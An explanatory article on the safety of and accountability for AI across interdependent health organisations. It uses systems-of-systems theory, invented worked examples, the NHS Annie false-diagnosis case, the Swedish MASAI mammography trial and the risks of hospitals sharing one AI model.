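# AI in hospitals and national health systems: safety and accountability across interdependent institutions

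## What is a system of systems, and why is a health service one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care includes software that reads scans, drafts clinical notes, sorts referrals and estimates which patients may become seriously ill. A hospital usually buys such a product for one task in one department, but the product also affects work elsewhere. Its output enters a patient's record, takes up places on a waiting list, prompts a letter to a family doctor, and changes the workload of laboratories and clinics that had no part in the purchase. Patient safety and accountability for failures therefore depend on all of these organisations together.

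In England's National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded service that provides most of the country's care, hospitals, general practices, laboratories and software suppliers each have their own managers, budgets and legal duties. The United States also has competing insurers and private hospital companies. In the European Union, each member state runs its own health system under shared laws on medical devices and AI. Engineers call such arrangements systems of systems. The term developed largely in defence and computing, and has a narrower meaning than it suggests.

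### From sociotechnical system to system of systems

A sociotechnical system consists of people, technology, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome. An X-ray department, for example, has machines and software, radiographers who take the images, radiologists who interpret them, a rota, and a rule about whom to telephone when an image shows something urgent. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) adapts a picture of such systems from the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera. It has four layers, each inside the next: the algorithm, the computer program that contains it, the interaction between program and user, and the sociotechnical system around them all.

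A test of an algorithm's accuracy covers only the innermost layer. Susanto and colleagues describe an AI tool that distinguishes strokes caused by a clot from strokes caused by bleeding, and performed well in deciding which patients should travel by air ambulance. In a region without air ambulances, the tool would be just as accurate but would change very little.

A system of systems is a set of systems that each have their own purpose and management and together produce something none produces alone. Each member is called a constituent system. A sociotechnical system, by contrast, can have a single purpose and a single management. Mark Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) points out that almost anything fits the term "system of systems" if it is read literally. Even a personal computer would count, because its disk drive is itself a system. Maier, an engineer at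 the Aerospace Corporation in the United States, wanted the term to cover only systems that engineers have to design and run differently, so he defined it by two conditions.

The constituent systems in a system of systems are independent in two ways. Operational independence means they could still do useful work for their own customers if the whole were taken apart. Managerial independence means they are bought separately, actually run themselves, and continue to operate apart from the whole. A missile is not a system of systems, because its motor and sensor are of no use on their own. A network of radars, missile batteries and command posts is one if the units can and do operate separately. It would not be one if a single owner bought and ran all of it and removed whatever allowed the units to work alone.

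Most accounts list five characteristics rather than two. Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems*, credit Maier with all five, as does SEBoK's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers. The other three are:

- evolutionary development, meaning that the whole is never finished, and that people add, remove and change its functions as they gain experience with it;
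- emergent behaviour, meaning that the whole does things that no constituent system does;
- geographic distribution, meaning that the constituent systems are often far apart and mostly exchange information rather than materials or energy.

A health service has all three of these features. The NHS has changed continually since 1948, its sites are spread across the country, and no single organisation in it takes a cancer patient from first symptom through diagnosis to treatment.

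Maier (1998), however, defines a system of systems by operational and managerial independence alone, and argues expressly against using distance or complexity as the test. An air defence system under one command poses much the same design problem whether it sits on a single warship or covers hundreds of square miles. Sage and Cuppan accept anything with "all or a majority" of the five characteristics. By that rule, a supermarket chain with one head office could qualify, because it is spread out, always changing and capable of things no single shop can do. Maier's stricter test seems better for questions of safety, because independence determines whether anyone has the authority to order a repair. In a large organisation under one management, someone can tell a department to work in a way that is bad for the department but good for the organisation. Maier thought it unlikely that an independent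 constituent system could be made to act to its own detriment.

In his account, a central body can shape little besides the interfaces, the standards by which the constituent systems communicate. He repeats an engineers' rule of thumb that the interfaces hold both the greatest leverage in a design and the greatest dangers. In health care, the interfaces include referral letters, formats for laboratory results and codes for diagnoses.

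The organisations in a health service are clearly managed independently, but how far they can operate independently varies. A general practice can treat most of its patients on a day when the local hospital's computers are down, whereas an emergency department that loses its outside laboratory is in serious trouble within hours. Maier thought systems that meet only one of these two conditions were typically troubled, and gave the example of the International Space Station, then under construction. Separate national agencies were building its parts, but the parts could do little alone. One Russian component had to be in place to keep the rest in orbit, and the American space agency had limited means to ensure it arrived on time or at all. Parts of a health service somewhat resemble this, so the service fits the textbook definition less neatly. The safety problem is also worse, because the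 organisations rely heavily on one another without the power to command one another.

### Which type fits?

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard that names health care among the fields it concerns, sorts systems of systems into four types. IEEE now lists that edition as superseded, but the four types are still commonly used. Maier described three of them, and the fourth, "acknowledged", was added later.

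In a directed system of systems, a central body manages the whole for specific purposes. The constituent systems could operate alone but normally subordinate their work to those purposes. An acknowledged system of systems has recognised objectives, a designated manager and its own resources, but the constituent systems keep their own ownership, objectives and funding, so change depends on agreements between them and the centre. In a collaborative one, the constituent systems cooperate more or less voluntarily towards agreed purposes. A virtual one has no central manager or agreed purpose, and any order arises from its members' separate actions. Maier's examples were an air defence network (directed), the Internet (collaborative) and a national economy (virtual).

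A hospital with one board and one budget barely qualifies for any of these, because its wards, operating theatres and pharmacy would achieve little by themselves and the board can instruct each of them. "Large sociotechnical system" is a plainer label and usually the right one. A hospital comes closer to a directed system of systems if some of its departments could stand alone, such as a laboratory that also sells tests to outside customers. The hospital's boundary can also be unclear, since a separate company may read the scans at night, and in the United States many doctors treat patients in hospitals that do not employ them.

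The software engineer Ian Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, doubts that fully directed systems exist, because management always works by negotiation and agreement. A hospital board, for example, often has to negotiate with its senior doctors to change their habits. Sommerville prefers to classify systems by governance, meaning how the members make decisions that bind them. One organisation may hold the governing authority, a voluntary body on which all the owners sit may hold it, or there may be no formal mechanism and only informal cooperation between managers.

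The NHS in England is best classed as an acknowledged system of systems, though the label doesn't fit perfectly. It has national objectives, funding and management, but its hospitals belong to NHS trusts and foundation trusts, which are public bodies with their own boards. Most general practices are independent businesses under contract. Integrated care boards, which are local public bodies, plan and pay for much of the care in their areas. The definition's "designated manager" is also not quite a single body. The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* reports that part of the government's case for reform is that local services now answer to "two centres": NHS England, the national body that runs the service, and the Department of Health and Social Care.

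The Health Bill would abolish NHS England and merge its functions into the Department. The government's summary of impact assessments for the *Health Bill* (2026) says this is planned for March 2027, subject to Parliament's approval. The Bill has passed from the Commons to the Lords, according to the law firm Weightmans in *Health Bill 2026* (2026). The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the Bill as a turn from an arm's-length model towards direct ministerial control. In the standard's terms, this is a move from an acknowledged system of systems towards a directed one. Some of the Bill's details fit that reading. According to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?*, integrated care boards would no longer have to include representatives of general practices, local councils and NHS trusts. Their duty to work together to keep local trusts financially healthy would be replaced by spending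 objectives that the Secretary of State sets.

The move would still have limits. Ministers still could not intervene in individual clinical decisions, and general practices and suppliers would remain separate businesses. The government describes the reform as devolving power, whereas The King's Fund sees a risk that it will centralise it. The type that fits the NHS may therefore differ by relationship: close to directed between minister and trust, acknowledged between the national centre and general practice, and ordinary commerce between a trust and a software company that also sells to thirty other countries.

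US health care as a whole is closer to virtual. Federal and state governments, employers, insurers, hospital companies and doctors' groups have different purposes, and no single body manages the whole. The federal government has a lot of influence through the conditions it attaches to Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Maier allowed for such influence in his own example, noting that politicians consciously try to design national economies without gaining control of them. US health care also contains smaller systems of other types. The Veterans Health Administration, a federal agency that owns and runs its own hospitals, is close to directed, and regional exchanges through which rival hospitals share records are mostly collaborative.

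The classification helps managers avoid assuming power they lack. Maier wrote that people who treat a collaborative system as a directed one have less control than they believe and count on cooperation across administrative boundaries that will not reliably occur. If a national office wants every hospital to switch off faulty software by Friday, it can order this in a directed system but can only request it in a collaborative one, where it also needs some way of finding out who has complied.

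### Levels, and what lies between them

Constituent systems can be nested or overlapping. Nested systems lie one within another, as a ward lies in a hospital and a hospital in a national service. Overlapping systems share people, data, equipment or suppliers, but neither contains the other. A short note in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard allows for overlap by letting a constituent system be part of more than one system of systems. Everyday examples are a laboratory that tests blood for two hospital trusts and sixty general practices, and a radiologist who works for a hospital by day and reads scans for a private company in the evening. When systems are nested, somebody higher up usually has authority over both parties to a dispute, but when they only overlap, there may be nobody with that authority.

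The best-known picture of safety in large organisations is a picture of nesting. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, set it out in 1997 in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He drew six levels, one above another:

1. government, which makes laws;
2. regulators and professional associations, which turn laws into rules;
3. the company, which turns rules into policy;
4. management, which turns policy into plans;
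5. staff, who carry out the plans;
6. the work itself, with its physical hazards.

Decisions pass down the levels, and information about what is happening passes back up. For example, a minister's target for cancer waiting times reaches a radiographer as a longer list of patients. If the longer list leads to hurried images, that information has to pass through the department's manager and the hospital's board before the minister can take account of it. Rasmussen argued that safety depends on the whole loop. People at every level face pressure to save money and effort, and each adapts in ways that make sense locally. As a result, work can move gradually towards the limit of what is safe without anyone having decided that it should. Safety researchers have since based several methods of analysis on these levels. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a study for the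 Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, uses just three layers: governance, management, and task and technical.

A ladder of this sort describes one organisation and those above it, but much of a health service depends on relationships between organisations on different ladders. A software supplier serves forty hospitals and is subordinate to none of them. A laboratory has its own board, managers and staff, and so its own ladder, but it sends results to staff on several others. Staff record a patient's care in an electronic health record, a system of software and data that other services also read, so one doctor's entry can affect decisions made by people the doctor will never meet. Patients also move between ladders and are often the only people present at every stage of their own care, but the ladders do not include them.

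Rasmussen was aware of the problem. He showed how, before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people in separate organisations had made decisions about ship design, harbour design, scheduling and other matters that suited local needs but combined badly. The six levels are a sound way to ask who governs a given piece of work, but a poor way to find out who else it affects.

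### Safety as an emergent property

Safety is an emergent property, which means it belongs to a whole system, arises from interactions among the parts, and cannot be determined by examining any single part. A case that does not involve AI shows why.

Suppose a man takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has been stable on it for years. A hospital treats him for a chest infection with clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and so cause bleeding. The hospital doctor knows this, has good reason to choose the drug, and asks in the discharge letter for a blood test within three days. The man's general practice reads such letters within five working days, its agreed standard. A third organisation runs the clinic that monitors his warfarin. His next routine test there is in five weeks, and nobody has told the clinic about the antibiotic. On the sixth day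 he is back in hospital with a serious bleed.

An inspector could audit the hospital's prescribing, the practice's handling of letters and the clinic's punctuality, and pass all three. The hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions) lay in the combination of a practice that took five days to read its letters and a drug whose effect builds up in less time than that. Having the hospital book the test itself would be a sensible repair to the connection between the organisations, but the hospital would have no reason to make it unless it knew how long the practice takes to read its letters.

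In her foreword to *Safer Complex Systems*, the engineer Judith Hackitt describes simple failures in one place that have disproportionate effects elsewhere. In the warfarin case, the patient bled even though no organisation had failed by its own standards. Calling safety emergent means that someone could have predicted the bleed only by looking at all three organisations at once. The quality of each part still matters, since a doctor who had never heard of the interaction would have made things worse.

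The case also shows why people argue at cross purposes about blame. Three words need separate meanings.

- Responsibility means having a task or duty, as the practice had the task of reading the letter, or else having contributed to an outcome, as all three organisations did.
- Accountability means being obliged to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences.
- Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

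An organisation can have one of these without the others. For instance, the clinic contributed to the bleed but might well owe the patient nothing in law.

### A worked example: the chest X-ray network

In an invented region, seven hospitals, A to G, share a set of CT scanners and one cancer clinic. A CT scan shows the lungs in far more detail than a chest X-ray, but it takes up scarcer equipment and staff. Hospitals A to E have begun to use an AI tool that flags chest X-rays that may show lung cancer, so that those patients can have a CT scan quickly. Hospitals F and G do not use the tool. One company, the manufacturer, develops the tool and is legally answerable for placing it on the market. Another company's platform carries images from the hospitals to the tool and returns the results. A national programme pays for this. Hospitals A to E are the deployers, the organisations that put the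 tool into use.

| Who | What they control | What they do not control |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The model, its updates, and its stated intended use (the purpose, users, patients and setting for which it is meant) | How staff respond to a flag; how many CT appointments exist |
| Platform company | Whether images and results arrive, and how fast | What the tool flags |
| National programme | The money, its conditions and its end date | Daily use in any hospital |
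| Medical device regulator | Whether the tool may be on the market for its intended use | Local staffing and waiting lists |
| Hospitals A to E, each separately | Whether to use the tool, who reviews a flag, and which patients to refer for CT | The model; the referrals that other hospitals make |
| Managers of the shared CT scanners | Opening hours and the order of the waiting list | How many referrals arrive |
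| Cancer clinic | Its appointments and its rules for accepting patients | How many scans show something suspicious |
| Hospitals F and G | Their own X-ray reading and their own referrals | Whether the other five use the tool, and how |

The systems in this network both nest and overlap. Each radiology department is part of a hospital, and each hospital is part of the national service. Hospitals A and F overlap because their patients wait for the same scanners, though neither hospital has authority over the other. The manufacturer and the platform company overlap with all five deployers and, very probably, with hospitals in other regions that nobody in this region deals with.

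A diagram of Rasmussen's levels for Hospital F would run from the government through the regulators and the hospital's board down to the radiographer at the machine. It would leave out the tool, its manufacturer, the platform and the programme that pays for them, because Hospital F deals with none of them. Yet a patient at Hospital F may wait longer for her CT scan if the tool doubles the number of people whom Hospitals A to E send for one. The time from a suspicious X-ray to a diagnosis matters more to her than anything else in the table, and none of the eight parties listed there controls it.

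## How does an AI output in one service cause harm in another?

An AI output affects a patient only when a person or other software acts on it. When it harms a patient of another service, it usually does so through a record that both services read, a resource that both use, or work that one passes to the other.

### The steps from output to harm

In the invented chest X-ray network, the chain could run as follows:

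1. Output: the tool flags a chest X-ray at Hospital A as suspicious.
2. Human reading: a radiologist looks at the image and the flag, and is unsure.
3. Action: she requests a CT scan.
4. Effect on a shared resource or record: the request takes a place on the waiting list that all seven hospitals use.
5. Decision elsewhere: the managers of the scanners offer a patient at Hospital F a later date than she would otherwise have had.
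6. Patient outcome: the patient at Hospital F learns later that she has cancer, which may or may not affect how well her treatment works.

Nobody in this chain need have made a mistake, and the flag may even have been correct.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a similar path in five stages, but theirs starts earlier, with a weakness in the data, design or software. The next stages are the AI's behaviour, the way people and their routines handle the output, and the resulting decision or effect on the system. The last is harm. They want to keep people from treating every technical error as an injury, since staff catch many errors. They also want to keep people from assuming that a correct output is safe, since it can still produce more referrals or checking than a service can cope with. For each stage they propose a "gate" that specifies what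 to measure, who is answerable for it, and when that person must step in.

The scheme is a proposal, supported by studies chosen to illustrate the argument rather than found through a systematic literature search. The paper states that its template "has not been prospectively validated", so it is unknown whether a hospital that used the gates would harm fewer patients.

The evidence for single links in the chain is better. In a randomised study that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, 457 clinicians judged written cases, and advice from a systematically biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Pictures meant to explain the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Of 266 reports to the US regulator about machine-learning devices in actual use, 16% described actual harm and 9% described consequences for the delivery of care. These percentages do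 not show how often the devices cause harm, because nobody knows how many times clinicians used them without incident.

Few studies follow an output across several steps. One that did covered 1,469 consultations in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a large language model (software that generates text) advised the clinicians. Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. They also found that an existing risk had been fully dealt with in 118 consultations. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the AI. Many bad outputs evidently never reach the patient. But a 14-day outcome would miss harm from a wrong diagnosis that another service reads in the notes a year later.

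Jabin (2026), in *Why digital health fails silently*, proposes a theory of why such late effects are hard to trace. An error enters at one step, such as data entry or a software setting, and appears at another, such as a prescription, a scan or a referral. The clinician who sees the effect often lacks the information to find its origin, and it may be unclear whose job it was to check. Jabin developed the theory from research on incidents with health software, and it has not yet been tested either.

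### Through the record: the Annie case

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, a regular check that the NHS offers to people with diabetes. He had never been diagnosed with diabetes. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), a report for Fortune magazine, describes his medical record.

A patient went to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, a summary appeared in his record, labelled as the work of Annie, a tool made by the company Anima Health. General practices use Anima's system to process incoming documents, and it suggests summaries and codes for them. This summary listed chest pain, shortness of breath and likely angina from coronary artery disease, together with type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. It did not mention tonsillitis. Its supposed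 source was a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, told Fortune that, as a safeguard, a person had to review every document before anyone acted on it or filed it. He said a medical summariser, who transfers information from documents into patients' records, noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions. A compliance statement that Anima Health (2025) had issued in June covers its voice tool and does not explain why Annie invented a hospital.

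The reviewer noticed the errors but saved the uncorrected draft, so training staff to be more sceptical of AI would not have helped much. Software that made an uncorrected draft harder to save might have helped. An NHS worker quoted anonymously by Fortune thought such slips "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. That is compatible with Noble's account, since a person made the slip, but it mattered because the tool's summary was wrong. Whether that person should be blamed is a separate question.

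Fortune could only presume that the summary led to the invitation, but the usual route is well documented. *Diabetic eye screening cohort management*, official guidance for England, requires local eye screening services to build their lists mainly from a system called GP2DRS, which extracts the details of patients whose general practice has recorded a code for diabetes. *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)*, a notice from NHS Digital, the body then in charge of NHS data, says that the extraction removes the need for manual processing and is "entirely reliant on correct information being recorded in GP systems". If the false diagnosis reached the screening service this way, the service acted properly in inviting a man whose record showed that he had diabetes, and it had no reason to ask who or what had written the entry.

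The error came to light by luck, rather than through a planned check on the AI. The man took the letter for an administrative mistake, but he had a routine blood test booked for the next day. The nurse there questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him. The harm was limited to a brief worry and an unnecessary invitation, but it could have been worse if a doctor treating him in an emergency had relied on the false diagnosis of heart disease or the list of medicines he did not take. The NHS worker pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not notice such an error.

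The opposite error, in which a summary leaves out a true diagnosis of diabetes, would be harder to notice. If nobody adds the code, the extraction misses the patient, and he receives no invitation unless someone refers him directly. He also gets no unexpected letter that would prompt him or a nurse to check his notes. The cases that newspapers report are therefore likely to be those in which the patient saw some sign of the error.

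One news report about one patient cannot show how often this happens. Faults spread by the same route before AI, and they can reach many people. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a failure in the national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women, and errors in matching codes for QRisk2, a calculator of heart disease and stroke risk, that affected 270,000 people. AI adds a new source of plausible but false entries. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, the national body that speaks for patients, found such errors in the output of ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts notes. If the clinician misses such a mistake when reviewing the notes, the next service reads it as fact, and later AI systems may learn from it.

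### Through shared capacity: the CT queue

When services share equipment, an AI product can harm another hospital's patients without any error. This kind of harm may be harder to trace than harm from a false entry in a record, which is an error that somebody could find.

Suppose the seven hospitals in the invented network together take 2,000 chest X-rays a week, and readers flag 3% of them for a CT scan. That makes 60 requests a week for the 70 slots on the shared scanners. Hospitals A to E then start using the tool, and the share flagged across the region rises to 4%, or 80 requests a week. The queue now grows by 10 patients a week and reaches 260 after 26 weeks. A patient who joins it then waits about 3.7 weeks, whichever hospital sent her. These figures are invented.

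Ten patients take up a seventh of a week's scanning, so the wait grows by one day every week, even for patients from Hospitals F and G, which send no more people than before.

The scanners can handle requests from 3.5% of the X-rays, so the size of a rise matters less than where it starts. A rise from 3% to 3.4% would cause no lasting queue, although some patients would wait because requests arrive unevenly and the service would be close to its limit. A rise of the same size from 3.4% to 3.8% would start a queue that grows by six patients a week, even if the tool were just as accurate.

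A queue also remains after its cause has ended. If the proportion flagged fell back to 3% after 26 weeks, the 10 spare slots a week would take another 26 weeks to clear the backlog. If the proportion stayed at 4%, raising the number of slots to 80 a week would only stop the backlog from growing. Clearing the backlog in 13 weeks would take 100 slots a week.

The extra flags may also help find more cancers. Over 26 weeks the hospitals would make 520 extra requests. If one in 40 of these led to a cancer that readers would otherwise have missed, 13 people would learn of it sooner, some perhaps by many months. But everyone else in the queue would face a delay of up to 26 days, including people whose cancer a radiologist would have spotted without help. An accuracy test can help estimate the number of extra cancers found, but not the harm caused by the delay. Managers could also prioritise scans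 for the most suspicious cases. This would protect the patients most likely to have cancer, but others would wait even longer, including a few whose cancer looks harmless on an X-ray.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin argue that a threshold which finds more cases can still make care worse if the referrals exceed what specialists or scanners can handle. They cite no field study of this happening. They recommend modelling the extra demand before a product goes into use and monitoring waiting times afterwards. They also recommend that organisations agree in advance what to do if capacity runs out, such as adjusting the threshold, adding capacity, using the product for fewer patients or withdrawing it.

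This is sensible for a single hospital, but in the X-ray network no organisation has all these powers. The managers of the scanners would be the first to see the queue, but they cannot change the flags. Hospital A can stop using the tool, but its figures may look excellent, since its radiologists are finding more cancers and its share of the extra requests is only a few a week. Somebody would have to add up the requests from all five hospitals to see that they exceed the limit.

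### Through shifted work

Capacity includes staff time as well as machines. An AI product that saves time for one group of staff can leave another group to do the checking, correcting or follow-up. The time saved is easy to measure because the product was bought to save it, but the extra work is harder to measure when the second group works for a different organisation.

A hospital can overstate the time AI saves if it ignores the extra work created elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, a hospital clinic uses AI to draft 200 letters a week to general practices and saves three minutes on each, or ten hours in all. One letter in ten is unclear about a change of medicine, and practice staff spend 15 minutes resolving each one, or five hours a week in all. The net saving is therefore five hours, but the hospital counts ten. The extra work is spread over so many practices that none of them has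 much reason to complain. If one letter in five were unclear, there would be no net saving, but the hospital would still count ten hours.

There is little real evidence on this. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, studied an AI system that several UK general practices used to sort patients' requests. A patient fills in one of about 100 online questionnaires. Software applies clinical rules to the answers and searches the patient's own words for worrying phrases. It suggests which team should deal with the request, how (in person, by video, by telephone or by text), and how urgently. Staff can accept all three suggestions with one click.

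That click is a small part of the work. Wilson and colleagues counted up to five kinds of user for a single request: the patient, the person who sorts the request, the person who agrees a time with the patient, the person who enters the appointment, and the clinician who deals with the problem. They timed the sorting before and after the system was introduced, compared the patterns of decisions, and interviewed staff. They found that some practices could save time, depending on how they had worked before, but found no evidence that decisions became more or less accurate.

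The work of booking appointments also changed, but the researchers could not study the consequences within the evaluation. They heard, only anecdotally, that some patients had to make more effort to get an appointment. The practices may therefore have saved staff time partly by creating more work for booking staff and patients, but the study does not provide enough evidence to confirm this.

It did detect one side effect unrelated to the algorithm. To make room for the AI's suggestions, the developer replaced eight time-based labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with three descriptions: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label corresponded to a new one, so the proportions should have stayed roughly the same, but they shifted significantly before the AI influenced any decisions. A test of the algorithm's suggestions alone would have missed this shift, which affected how soon patients were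 seen.

Shifting work can also weaken a safeguard that someone else relies on. In the Annie case, the practice's protection against false summaries was a staff member with enough uninterrupted time to correct and save a document. A practice that introduces such a tool to reduce that time may also weaken this protection.

### A pathway with good results: breast screening in Sweden

The effects of an AI output beyond its first reader need not be harmful, and they can be measured. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden followed women from the reading of their X-rays to any cancers that appeared in the next two years. Breast screening could produce a queue like the one for CT, since more suspicious findings mean more women called back for tests.

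*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that, between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, the standard practice in Europe. In the other group, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but the radiologists had instructions to read the image before turning the marks on.

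| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Meetings of two radiologists over difficult cases | 2,023 | 1,958 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and this added little work at the next step. There were 83 more recalls, which correspond to 76 more cancers and seven more false alarms, and the difference in the recall rate was not statistically significant. There were 65 extra meetings over the whole trial, compared with 48,444 fewer readings.

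Hernström and colleagues credit part of this to the radiologists, who kept the final decision. The software marked about 1% of the examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If every flag had led to a recall, the clinics that do the follow-up tests would have been busier. In a modelling study, *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI reading alone missed the fewest cancers but produced 4,097 false positives, raising concerns about the further investigations these would require. How a service uses the software therefore seems to matter for the rest of the pathway at least as much as how many cancers the software can detect.

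Some cancers found at screening would never have caused trouble, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found between rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did so. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the 12% difference could easily be due to chance.

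Other results in the final analysis were favourable. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive.

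Such a trial was easier to run in Swedish breast screening than it would be in much of health care, because one public programme invited the women and researchers could identify cancers through a regional cancer registry. Results may be worse in other settings, because the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, nearly all of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening images, and Swedish recall rates were already low. Neither analysis includes among its outcomes how long women waited for further tests or treatment, or whether other patients of the same clinics waited longer, so the question raised by the CT example remains open. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* estimates that AI slightly raises the cost of screening but lowers long-term costs because cancers are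 found earlier. If one organisation pays for screening and another for cancer treatment, the one that buys the software would pay more without receiving the savings.

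## What changes when many hospitals rely on the same model or supplier?

A fault in an AI product that many hospitals use can harm patients in all of them at once, even if the hospitals never share records or transfer patients to one another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several parts fail together because they share a component, a supplier or an assumption.

### The same average, a very different worst year

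Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI model, and any model has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious fault. If every hospital has its own model and the faults are independent, an average of five hospitals have a fault each year. If all 100 share one model, the average is still five, because there is a 5% chance that all 100 have the fault and a 95% chance that none does.

The spread around that average is ten times as large with one shared model as with separate models. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year departs from the average, is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2 hospitals, with separate models. With one shared model, it is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.8 hospitals.

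The spread matters because hospitals cover for one another. Suppose neighbouring hospitals can take over the work of up to ten hospitals that have lost their model. The last row of the table gives the average number of hospitals left without cover. All the figures are invented.

| | 100 separate models | Five models, 20 hospitals each | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals with a fault | 5 | 5 | 5 |
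| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 9.7 | 21.8 |
| Chance of a year with no fault anywhere | 0.6% | 77% | 95% |
| Chance that all 100 have a fault | practically zero | about 1 in 3 million | 5% |
| Average number of hospitals without cover | 0.02 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The average number of hospitals without cover is more than 200 times higher with a shared model than with separate models. But with a shared model, 19 years in 20 pass without incident, so managers could easily take a long quiet run as evidence of safety.

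Real hospitals usually fall between these extremes because products from different companies may share training data or software. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that faults at different hospitals are independent. If ρ is the correlation between faults at any two hospitals, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 × (1 + 99ρ). A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 2.2 to 7.2.

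### Algorithmic monoculture

The best-known theory of shared algorithms is about hiring rather than medicine. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. They accept that shared algorithms carry a similar risk, but ask whether monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

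In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the human evaluators are, there can be a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their human evaluators.

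The firm that chooses second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on a list whose first name is already taken. With its own evaluator, it would get a fresh assessment of everyone who remains. The proof requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either is still better on average than the second name. It also requires that a firm does better when it chooses after a less accurate rival.

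This is an argument about what can happen, and the effect may be small. In one example, three firms each hire one of four candidates, whose quality lies between 0 and 1. The average quality of the people hired is about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

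The theorem fits health care poorly because it concerns institutions that take turns choosing from one list. Two hospitals with the same sepsis model do not do this, and a correct warning in one does not reduce the number of correct warnings available to the other. The theorem would fit better if hospitals used the same software to recruit junior doctors. For diagnosis and triage, the more serious concern is that hospitals sharing a model all fail together when conditions change, a risk that Kleinberg and Raghavan took as already familiar.

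### When every model fails the same person

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examines shared algorithms from the perspective of the people they are used to assess. It defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same individuals or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. The measure is the share of people whom all the models fail, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two models each fail 10% of patients, both would fail the same patient 1% of the time by chance. If both actually fail the same 5% of patients, the measure is 5. If the models are identical, they fail the same 10% and the measure is 10.

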